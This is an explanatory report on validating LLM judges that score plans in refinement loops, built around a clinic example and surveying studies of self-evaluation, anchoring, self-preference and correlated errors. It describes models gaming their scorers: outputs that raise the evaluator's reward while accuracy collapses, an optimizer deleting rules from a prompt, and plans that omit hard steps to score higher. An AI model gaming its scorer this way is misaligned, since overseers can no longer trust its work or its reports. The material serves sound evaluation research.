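With training, the same process can run for much longer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on school mathematics problems without giving it the right answers. After each solution, they asked an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". In the main experiment, the evaluator was the same model as the generator.

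At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers, and accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or claiming that it was the only logical conclusion.

Averaging the verdicts of four evaluator models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Adding the correct answer to the evaluator's prompt for some problems did prevent it. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the prompts had known answers, and declined only slightly when 1% did. The evaluator could then detect a wrong answer on those problems however confident the solution sounded, and this was apparently enough to stop training from rewarding empty assertions on the other problems as well.

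Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar gap in models trained on the same kind of problem but prevented from reasoning at length. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Early stopping, which Rentschler and Roberts say can avoid the collapse, would not have made these models accurate, because the judge already passed most wrong answers at the start of training.

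Both studies concern mathematics, where the right answer is easy to look up. A company that trains a generator on hundreds of planning problems could mix in past cases with known results. The manager has one problem and doesn't know its answer, so she can't use this remedy directly.

### Evidence from newer models

The essay and translation experiments used models now several generations old. No published work appears to have repeated either experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

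The nearest substitute, *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), tests whether newer models can improve their answers at all. It gave 34 models 1,000 problems from law, the humanities, mathematics and other fields. GPT-4.1 checked each answer against that problem's checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. In one condition the models revised their answers without guidance, and in the other they were told which items they had failed. The table gives the percentage of answers that met every item.

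| Model | First answer | Fifth version, no feedback | Fifth version, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |

The models could correct a fault once it was pointed out but were bad at finding faults themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it received the whole checklist without being told which items it had failed.

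The success with feedback should be interpreted cautiously, because GPT-4.1 both supplied the feedback and graded the result. Experts had approved 96% of the checklist items in a sample, but that approval did not check whether the revised answers met the items in substance. In a more informative test, the models received feedback on only half the items. They fixed those but still had trouble with the rest. For a plan, the items without feedback could include everything that nobody thought to put in the rubric.

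Revision without feedback can also damage good work. Between DeepSeek-R1's second and third versions, 19.1% of the verdicts changed from correct to incorrect and only 8.1% changed from incorrect to correct.

### Where refinement improves the result

Research plans are closer to the clinic's problem, and several studies report that refinement improves them. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), judges from other model families, who didn't know which method had produced each idea, gave refined research ideas an average of 6.87 on a 9-point scale, compared with 5.31 for ideas that the system had only generated or ranked. The gain therefore probably didn't come only from the original judge's preferences, but all the judges were models, and the paper says its panel doesn't replace expert review.

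*LLM-REVal* (2025) had language models review scientific papers, revised the rejected ones using the reviews, and submitted them again. The average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for papers written by models and from 5.66 to 6.02 for papers written by people. Since model reviewers wrote the feedback and gave the new scores, the increase could reflect better papers or papers better fitted to model reviewers. The earlier research-plan study by Goel and colleagues used expert comparisons, which are stronger evidence that optimising against a model's rubric can help, though its plans also grew longer until the researchers capped their length.

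*Assisting Research Proposal Writing with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four of six proposals contained false or inaccurate references. After instructions to correct them, the share of correct references rose over three rounds, a gain readers can check by looking up the references. Quality scores also rose, by between 4% and 11%, but readers can't check them the same way.

Code repair also depends on good feedback. According to *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), an earlier study by Olausson and colleagues found only modest gains when a model repaired its own programs, because the model couldn't give itself useful feedback. The gains were largest when a stronger model repaired a weaker one's drafts, and human feedback was much better than the model's own.

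Refinement seems to work when the feedback contains correct information that the generator lacked. Feedback that identifies a broken travel constraint, a missing word or a false reference meets this condition, but "Make the management structure clearer" may not. If the scorer's own rating is the only evidence of improvement, useful feedback looks the same as feedback that only raises the rating, as in the worked model.

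### Settings for a refinement loop

The judge should start each round in a new session that contains the task, the current plan and the relevant facts. It should not see earlier drafts, its previous comments or the generator's reasons for the changes. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. It measured F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of planted errors the review found.

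| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, text only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| New session, text and original prompt | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new session was clearly better than reviewing a second time in the same session, which is what a loop does after its first round. The new session's small lead over a single review in the same session could be chance. Even in a new session, the reviewer found only 27% of the planted errors, so a clean context doesn't make a judge reliable.

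Earlier scores can also affect later ones. In a system described in *AI Scientists for Building Virtual-Cell Models* (2025), several models revise research plans for up to 20 rounds, stopping early once every plan scores at least 0.8 and the scores nearly agree. The previous score makes up 30% of each new one. This smooths out noise, but if a plan is overrated in one round, some of the error carries into the next, even if the passage that caused it is gone.

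A judge that can read its old score may anchor on it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a test that the clinic could copy. The judge scores the same text under three conditions: on its own, with a note that it is a revision, and with both the note and an earlier score. If the averages differ, the judge is responding to something other than the plan. Twenty old plans and a few dozen calls would be enough for a rough check.

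Wahi's field report describes prompt-improvement loops in which the model that writes the changes keeps its conversation during retries so that it remembers the objections to its previous attempts. Wahi acknowledges that this memory can also lead the loop to fit the grader instead of the task. His loops allow three retries for each kind of rejection and then return to the last good version.

A limit of two or three rounds suits plans as well. In the essay experiment, most of the improvement people could see came from the first rewrite. Even the scorer's ratings may stop rising soon afterwards. *Evolving and Executing Research Plans via Double-Loop Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) developed research plans using model reviews, and the average score was the same in the fifth generation as in the fourth. A clinic with a budget of twenty calls would probably learn more from several separate drafts,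 each revised twice, than from one draft revised nineteen times, although nobody in these studies has compared the two for plans.

The feedback should include facts from outside the loop. The scorer can't assess whether a second receptionist is affordable without the budget, or whether reminders would help without the number of patients who miss appointments. A program could supply both figures in every round. Without such facts, feedback can be worse than none. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote fault reports on answers that had to follow exact instructions, another model revised the answers, and a program checked the revisions. When Gemini lacked the information it needed, its reports did harm, both after one round and after three. It still listed at least 12 defects on 397 of 1,080 answers.

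The outside facts also have to be right. In one of Wahi's contract suites, a software bug had labelled an agreement with missing tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the loop counted this as a mistake, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

Finally, the loop should save every version with a record of what changed. Wahi's loops undid six changes because a pass rate had fallen, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Such a rule catches edits that lower the score, but it misses growing bias, which raises the score. A held-out judge, such as the clinic's experienced receptionist, should therefore read the saved versions in random order and choose among them.

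## Testing the scorer against outcomes and human judgment

Comparing the scores with an experienced receptionist's verdicts on the clinic's saved plans can also help show how often the scorer passes bad plans and rejects good ones. The comparison is useful only if she reads the kind of plans the loop returns and her verdicts are closer to the truth than the scores are, and either condition can fail.

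### The order of the work

1. Decide what counts as a good plan. The clinic might choose "shortens the average wait by more than the manager's plan within three months, without exceeding the budget". A measured result is the best standard. If nobody can wait three months, the standard becomes the judgment of people who know the work, and the clinic should say so when it reports the error rates.

2. Draw the plans. Take random samples of first drafts, last-round drafts, plans that passed and plans that failed, and record how many plans each group contains.

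3. Hide the source and the score. The judges shouldn't know who or what wrote a plan, which round it comes from or how it scored. Adding the manager's plan and a few other human plans in the same format makes the source harder to guess.

4. Write down a pass mark, the result the scorer must reach before the clinic will rely on it.

5. Label the plans. Two people judge each plan separately and only then discuss their disagreements.

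6. Compare the labels with the scores, and compute t, f and the precision.

The clinic sets the pass mark before it sees the labels because people easily find excuses for a result they have already seen. If a bad plan does as much harm as a good plan does good, more than half of the plans that pass must be good, which means a precision above 50%. With 40 passing plans to check, the clinic could require at least 26 good ones, since a scorer with 50% precision would reach 26 only 4% of the time. A scorer with 80% precision would almost certainly meet this mark, but one with 60% would meet it only a third of the time, although it is good enough to use. To have an 80% chance of recognising that a scorer with 60% precision is good enough, the clinic would need to check about 150 plans.

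Judges' mistakes most distort the figures for whichever kind of plan is rarer. Suppose 10 of 100 plans are good, and the scorer passes 9 of them and rejects every bad one. If the judges mistake 5 of the 90 bad plans for good ones, they will count 15 good plans, of which the scorer passed 9. The true-pass rate will seem to be 60% instead of 90%.

### Why the sample needs late drafts and high scores

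A scorer that does well on ordinary drafts can do badly on the ones a loop produces. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies checkers that learn from labelled examples to find the first faulty step in a piece of reasoning. A low error rate on random examples doesn't guarantee that a checker will stay accurate once a generator can keep replacing a rejected step until one passes. The generator gets many chances to find a faulty step that the checker accepts, and its later attempts may be unlike anything in the examples.

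The paper proposes a stricter goal, a checker that accepts no faulty reasoning on most problems. This can take far more data. In one version, where the checker learns from a single correct solution per problem, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of possible checkers, instead of the logarithm of that number. The theorems cover step-by-step reasoning, though Balcan and colleagues say their framework also applies to generating plans. A clinic can't get such a guarantee for a model that reads ordinary prose, but it can include drafts from the last round in its test.

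High-scoring plans also need their own sample because their scores are less correlated with true value. In the earlier example, where true value and noise were both standard normal, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71 over all plans but only 0.37 among plans that score above 2.

The scorer hasn't changed, and an extra point of score still predicts half a point of true value. But the scores above 2 are close together, so noise accounts for more of the differences between those plans. Conversely, if the true values in the test varied twice as much, perhaps because someone had added some very bad plans, the correlation would rise to 0.89. A high correlation on a varied set of plans is therefore weak evidence that the scorer can choose among the five best.

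Selection alone would produce a fall from 0.71 to 0.37. If the judges also find last-round plans worse than first drafts with the same score, the clinic has evidence of the growing bias that refinement can cause.

Drawing extra plans from one group distorts the error rates unless the clinic corrects for it. Suppose the loop generated 1,000 plans and 100 passed. The judges read 50 of the passes and 50 of the failures, and find 30 good plans among the passes and 5 among the failures. Counting directly gives a true-pass rate of 30/35, or 86%, and a false-pass rate of 20/65, or 31%. But each judged pass represents 2 plans and each judged failure represents 18, so the passes contain 60 good plans and 40 bad ones, and the failures contain 90 good and 810 bad. The corrected true-pass rate is 60/150, or 40%, and the corrected false-pass rate is 40/850, or about 5%. The precision is 60% either way,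 because it depends only on the passes.

### Plans for one problem or for many

As Iyengar's software repairs showed, a test that mixes problems can exaggerate how well a scorer chooses between plans for the same one.

The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen good plan scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scorer gives 1. Suppose the scorer gives 8 to every plan for an easy problem, where 80% of the plans are good, and 4 to every plan for a hard problem, where 20% are good. Within each problem the AUC is 0.5, since every plan has the same score. If equal numbers of plans from the two problems are pooled, the AUC is 0.80.

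The effect was smaller in Iyengar's data, where the AUC was 0.79 for patches pooled across issues and 0.75 within issues. The within-task figure is relevant for choosing a plan, while a clinic group deciding which of its sites has the most promising project would need the pooled figure.

### Correcting the pass rate

Once the clinic knows t and f, it can estimate how many plans in a new batch are good without judging them all. The observed pass rate is pt + (1 − p)f. Solving for p gives

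share of good plans = (observed pass rate − f) / (t − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Its example is a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3. If such a judge passes 42% of the clinic's plans, only 20% are good.

The correction becomes unstable when t and f are close. With a pass rate of 42% and t = 0.9, an error of two percentage points in f changes the answer from 20% to 17% or 23%. With the same pass rate, t = 0.5 and f = 0.4 also give 20%, but the answer is 33% if f is 0.38 and zero if f is 0.42.

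The error rates also have to be measured on answers from the generator being evaluated. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had model judges grade exam answers by two generators, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For one judge, Mistral Large, t − f on biology questions was 0.38 with Qwen's answers and 0.09 with Gemma's, a value that chance alone could produce. In one comparison, applying one generator's error rates to both produced corrected figures that ranked the more accurate generator lower, with apparent confidence. In mathematics the rates differed less and the corrections worked better.

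### How many passing plans to check

The simplest useful check is to draw passing plans at random and count the bad ones. If the judges check n plans and find no bad ones, the share of bad plans among all passes is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This bound is the share x at which a sample of n plans would still have a 5% chance of containing no bad ones. Solving (1 − x)^n = 0.05 gives x ≈ 3/n. If 30 plans are all good, up to about 10% of passes could still be bad. Showing that the share is below 1% takes about 300 plans, all good.

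The limit rises to about 4.7/n if the judges find one bad plan and to about 6.3/n if they find two. With 60 checked passes, the limits for zero, one and two bad plans are 5%, 8% and 10%. The rule assumes separate plans, so near-copies again add less evidence.

The clinic can get more from a few human judgments by combining them with many model scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. It gives valid confidence intervals whatever the quality of the model's predictions, and the intervals are narrower when the predictions are better. For an average, the version in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) is

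estimate = λ × (average score of unjudged plans) + average of (judgment − λ × score) over judged plans

The first term uses the scorer's scores, and the second corrects their bias. The user chooses λ, the weight on the scorer. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the scorer is biased, but λ affects its precision.

Suppose the clinic has 400 first drafts, and the receptionist has judged a random sample of 40. She expects those 40 to save an average of 5.4 minutes. The scorer's average prediction is 8.8 minutes for the same 40 and 9.0 for the other 360. With λ = 1, the estimate for all the drafts is 9.0 + (5.4 − 8.8) = 5.6 minutes. With λ = 0.5, it is 5.5.

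If her judgments are correct, and true savings and scoring errors both have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, her judgments alone give a 95% margin of ±0.62 minutes. Giving this noisy scorer full weight (λ = 1) widens the margin to ±0.69. With λ = 0.5 the margin is ±0.46, the same as 72 judgments would give without the scorer.

The gain depends on the correlation between scores and judgments. With a correlation of 0.71, an unlimited supply of scores can cut the variance of the estimate by half. Among passing plans, where the correlation is 0.37, it can cut the variance by only 14%. Model scores therefore save less human work on passing plans, which matter most to the user. The R package that accompanies *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) can calculate how many human judgments a larger study needs.

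### Expert ratings before and after the work

All these statistics are computed as if the receptionist's judgment were correct. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well expert opinion of a plan matches the result. They took research ideas about prompting language models, some written by human experts and some by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other experts had already rated these ideas. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers, of whom 19 carried out one of the human experts' ideas and 24 carried out one of the system's.

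The researchers each chose a topic and received a randomly selected idea on it, without knowing its source. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method, and spent 103 hours on average before writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the sources, rated the papers and code on similar scales from 1 to 10. Si and colleagues preregistered the design and hypotheses.

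| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four ratings. The AI ideas lost their lead and finished slightly behind, but when each idea is counted once, the final differences could be due to chance.

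Judging by the later reviews, the experts had overrated AI ideas by 1.35 points more than human ones on the overall rating. If the error were the same for both, it would cancel when a loop compares a new plan with a benchmark. But the clinic's loop compares AI plans with the manager's plan, so a similar difference would favor the AI plans in every comparison.

Part of the explanation is that the first reviewers often assumed a method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting if the experiments succeeded. The later reviewers could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some AI ideas had impressed the first reviewers by proposing studies that were too expensive to run. For six AI ideas, the researchers replaced a proposed human evaluation with an automatic one, which they never had to do for a human idea. Leaving out those six didn't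 change the conclusions. The experts who compared research plans for Goel and colleagues also found the trained model's plans weaker on feasibility.

Within each group, the early ratings hardly predicted the later ones. The correlation for the overall rating was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement about AI ideas, it was −0.32, but with only 24 ideas, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.09. The study is stronger evidence that ratings fell unequally between the two groups than that early ratings have no predictive value. The final ratings were also opinions, though of finished work. The AI ideas came from a model that is now several generations old, so the drop may be larger or smaller with current models.

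### Forecasts of business results

Models did much better in a test with live projects. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested them on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All had launched after the models' training cutoffs. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and ranked the projects by how much it predicted they would raise. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a rank correlation of 0.74 with the final amounts. The human evaluators, who included 346 managers and three investors, had correlations from 0.04 to 0.45.

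Nobody knew the results when the models made their forecasts, which rules out the most common way such a test misleads. But funds raised measure how well a project appeals to backers, not whether the product later works, and a model that judges a pitch as a backer would is well placed to predict that appeal. The 0.74 is also the best result from several models on the same 30 projects, so it is probably partly luck. And no generator had rewritten the pitches to get better ratings from Gemini. The result could give a clinic a reason to try a model as a forecaster, but the clinic would still need to test it on plans from its own loop.

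RouteCast is closer to a plan scorer. Models extract facts from a description of a business strategy, and a fixed program calculates a score from those facts. *From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) tested it on descriptions of companies that joined the start-up programme Y Combinator between 2012 and 2014. The main analysis covers 21 companies, 6 with good outcomes and 15 with bad ones.

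| Scorer | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RouteCast | 0.756 | 0.471 to 0.980 |
| Simple fixed formula | 0.700 | 0.406 to 0.948 |
| Model judge, names hidden | 0.678 | 0.419 to 0.897 |
| Model judge, names visible | 0.761 | 0.515 to 0.944 |

The first three intervals include 0.5, so those scorers may be no better than chance. The 6 good and 15 bad outcomes form only 90 pairs, and the judge ordered about seven more of them correctly when it saw the names. That gain may be chance, but it could also come from the judge having memorized what happened to some of the companies. Hiding the names doesn't fully prevent this, since a distinctive product can identify its maker.

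Manchuliantsau saved the scores before adding the outcomes, so the scores could not be adjusted afterward. However, the companies had played some part in developing the system, and he is building a commercial version of it. He presents the study as a test of feasibility, not as proof that RouteCast can forecast.

The tests also revealed a scoring fault that a search could exploit. RouteCast can split a strategy into steps, each with a cost and a chance of success, but deleting a risky step from the description could raise the score. In a loop, a generator could raise its score by leaving out the hardest part of the plan, which at the clinic might be persuading the doctors to change their hours.

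### How past cases give away the answer

The clinic could test its scorer on old plans with known results instead of waiting months for new ones. Forecasting researchers call this backtesting. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answer can leak into such a test.

The choice of test cases can reveal the outcome. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a tester includes that question in 2025 because the answer is now known, the answer must be no, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another could be answered without forecasting for similar reasons. Questions written from later news reports can also reveal their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened.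 In one dataset of this kind, even weak classifiers answered over 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly.

Search engines also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to pages from before 2020, and the engine returned articles about American politics, though the date took on that meaning only in 2021. Some pages carry an old date but contain newer text, while others really are old but rank highly because of what happened later.

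A model's training data may also include events from after its stated cutoff. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, but when the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend using events from after the model's release, or at least a few months after its stated cutoff.

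They also suggest keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. For the clinic, this means choosing old plans by when they began, not by whether anyone wrote up the result. If the archive contains reports on successes but little about abandoned projects, a scorer that gives higher scores to plans with complete paperwork will seem to predict success.

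The scorer should see each plan as it stood on the day the clinic approved it, because later versions may include corrections that reveal what went wrong. The clinic should remove names and dates, turn off web search, and ask the model afterwards whether it recognised the case. Scoring the plans again with the names visible would repeat Manchuliantsau's comparison. If the results improve a lot, the model's memory of the cases is probably contributing.

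### Plans that nobody carries out

Even a perfect archive lacks the results of plans the clinic rejected. If the clinic carries out only plans that pass the scorer, it can learn the scorer's precision but not t or f, because both rates depend on how many good and bad plans the scorer rejected. For example, a scorer that rejects nine in ten good plans can have the same record as one that rejects none.

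The clinic also can't observe what the wait would have been without the plan. If a mild winter brings fewer patients, almost any plan will seem to work. The clinic can get a fairer estimate of the plan's effect by trying it at one of two similar sites, or in alternate weeks if the effects of one week don't carry over into the next.

An organisation with many sites could test rejected plans by reserving a few trials for a lottery among safe and affordable plans, including some that fell below the scorer's threshold. It should record each plan's chance of selection so that it can weight the results as it would weight judgments from unequal samples. A single clinic can't run many such trials. It could test parts of rejected plans, such as a new reminder message sent to 50 patients, and rely on blind expert judgment for the rest, though that judgment can be weak, as it was for the research ideas.

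### Scorers that reject good work

Most validations test for bad plans that passed. In two audits, OpenAI closely examined failures and found that errors in the scorer caused many of them. Both audits concerned software tests, which check exact conditions and, unlike model judges, don't favor polished prose.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems, each with tests that a model's repair must pass. Three experts reviewed every problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any faults they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems.

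In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a specific implementation. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name that did not appear in the problem, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not specified in the problem.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI audited only the ones its model often failed, where unfair tests are most likely. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16% of the full set if every unaudited problem is sound. The audit is also a poor way to find tests that pass wrong repairs, because its sample would include few problems with very lenient tests.

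The audit also found leakage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. The scores therefore favored models that had seen the answer, whereas a harsh but fair scorer would still have favored the best work.

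OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents then judged 200 of the flagged tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, and a separate group of engineers, five per task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

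Those percentages count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, although neither detailed review covered them. It would have been useful to review a random sample of 60 as well. Finding none broken would limit the share of broken tasks among the 445 to about 5%. In the second audit, the engineers also found tests that were too lenient. They named tests that let incomplete repairs pass as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

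If a scorer rejects good plans at random, the loop only runs longer, but if it rejects every plan of a certain kind, no number of tries will get one through. For example, if the clinic's rubric requires a named person to follow up missed appointments, the scorer will fail a plan that lets patients rebook online, so staff have nobody to phone. The judges should read some rejected plans, including a few that scored just below the threshold, and compare the scorer's reason for each rejection with the original task, because a reason that appears nowhere in the task may indicate a fault in the rubric.

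## Checking whether scorer and generator make the same mistakes

How often a scorer passes bad plans depends on their source. Suppose the clinic's bad plans are either over budget or padded with meetings that don't shorten the wait, and the scorer passes 5% of the over-budget plans and 60% of the padded ones. If 80% of the staff's bad plans are over budget and 20% are padded, the scorer passes 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16% of them. If the generator's bad plans are 20% over budget and 80% padded, the scorer passes 49% of them. If a fifth of the plans from each source are good and the scorer passes 90% of those, its precision (the share of passed plans that are good) is 58% for the staff's plans and 31% for the generator's.

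In general, if a share gᵢ of the generator's bad plans have fault i, and the scorer passes plans with that fault with probability aᵢ, then

f = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + …

The scorer's and generator's errors are independent if the faults the generator commits most often are no more likely than other faults to get past the scorer. Independence isn't enough, since a scorer that decided by coin toss would be independent of the generator and still pass half of all plans. The clinic also needs f to be low.

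High average accuracy doesn't rule out shared errors. If 5% of the generator's plans are bad and the scorer passes every plan, the scorer is right 95% of the time without catching a single bad plan. Using a different prompt to score with the same model doesn't rule them out either. It can make the model check more carefully, as it did in Blocksworld, but if the model has no information that most missed appointments are on Mondays, that gap affects both the plan and its score.

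### Models from different companies

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a scorer from another company may still share the generator's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

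One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Being from the same company raised agreement by only 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company and size.

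Two models are likely to share more wrong answers than random choice would produce, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But faults that both models are prone to are the ones that matter in a loop. Errors in the answer key are a more serious objection, because two models that both answered correctly would be counted as sharing a mistake.

In a test closer to judging plans, the same study had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the pairings by hand and subtracted their ratings from the models'. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences correlated at about 0.65. Errors in the human ratings account for part of this correlation, because each error shifts both models' differences in the same direction.

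Raw agreement between two models is a poor measure of shared errors, since two good models agree mostly because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right 81% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer 0.3% of the time, so they would agree by chance on about 81.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 88%, the similarity is 0.36. The full measure also uses the probabilities each model gives to each answer.

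The researchers then had nine model judges, working without an answer key, mark written answers from 39 models. They measured how similar each model was to each judge using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The correlation between a model's mark and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because a more accurate model deserves higher marks and is also more like a good judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

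In a separate comparison of 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. This evidence is correlational and covers only questions with definite answers.

### Favouritism and deserved preference

If the same model generates and scores the plans, it might also favour its own writing. At the clinic, this would put the manager's human-written plan at a disadvantage. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person and asked which was better.

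The researchers had no human ratings showing which summary was better, so they compared the judges with each other. If GPT-4 and Llama 2 applied the same standard to the same pairs of summaries, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries and Llama 2's preference for its own would add up to 100%. The total was above 100% for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair was favouring its own summaries.

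GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, each model's preference for them grew as its recognition improved. This suggests that recognition causes favouritism but doesn't prove it. Swapping the labels that showed who wrote each summary reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one of the two sets of articles, so a loop should never show the scorer who wrote a plan.

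These models are several generations old, and a model that writes good answers may be right to prefer them. To separate deserved preference from favouritism, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check the answers. They looked at pairs with one right answer and one wrong answer. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in mathematics, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions.

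Both results can be true because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. If it is right in 95 of 100 such pairs and always chooses its own answer, 95% of its choices are correct, but it misses all of its own mistakes. In a loop, those mistakes are the plans the scorer has to catch. Having the judge reason at length before giving its verdict reduced the problem.

Passing or failing single answers is closer to what most loops do. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 21 models check solutions from themselves, from their own model family and from other families, across nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured how much checking helped by subtracting the generator's accuracy from the share of passed answers that were correct. Checking helped most across families and least when a model checked itself. Models that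 were better at solving the problems passed more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

Favouritism may not be the only reason self-checking helped so little. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Lu and colleagues suggest that a second check by the same model therefore finds few additional errors.

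### Judges related to the generator through training data

Models with different names can still be related, because developers often train smaller models on text that larger ones wrote. A clinic might generate plans with a small open model and unknowingly score them with that model's teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such relationships in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer 30,000 prompts, trained separate copies of a small model on each set of answers, and had the three teachers judge the students against each other.

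Their score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as judge. If both students win 60% of comparisons when their own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, each student's average is 50% and the score is 20%. The table shows the scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini under judges with different relationships to the models that wrote the training answers.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Score |
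|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different model in the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series from the same company | 2.8% |

For students of GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1%, even though the two teachers come from different companies. Both judges may still have been biased, because the score compares them with each other and any bias they share cancels out.

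The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, so the favouritism doesn't seem to depend on recognition. A small classifier could still identify the source 82% of the time, presumably from style and format. In a later test, having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style lowered the bias score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming. Judging plans is probably closer to judging writing than mathematics.

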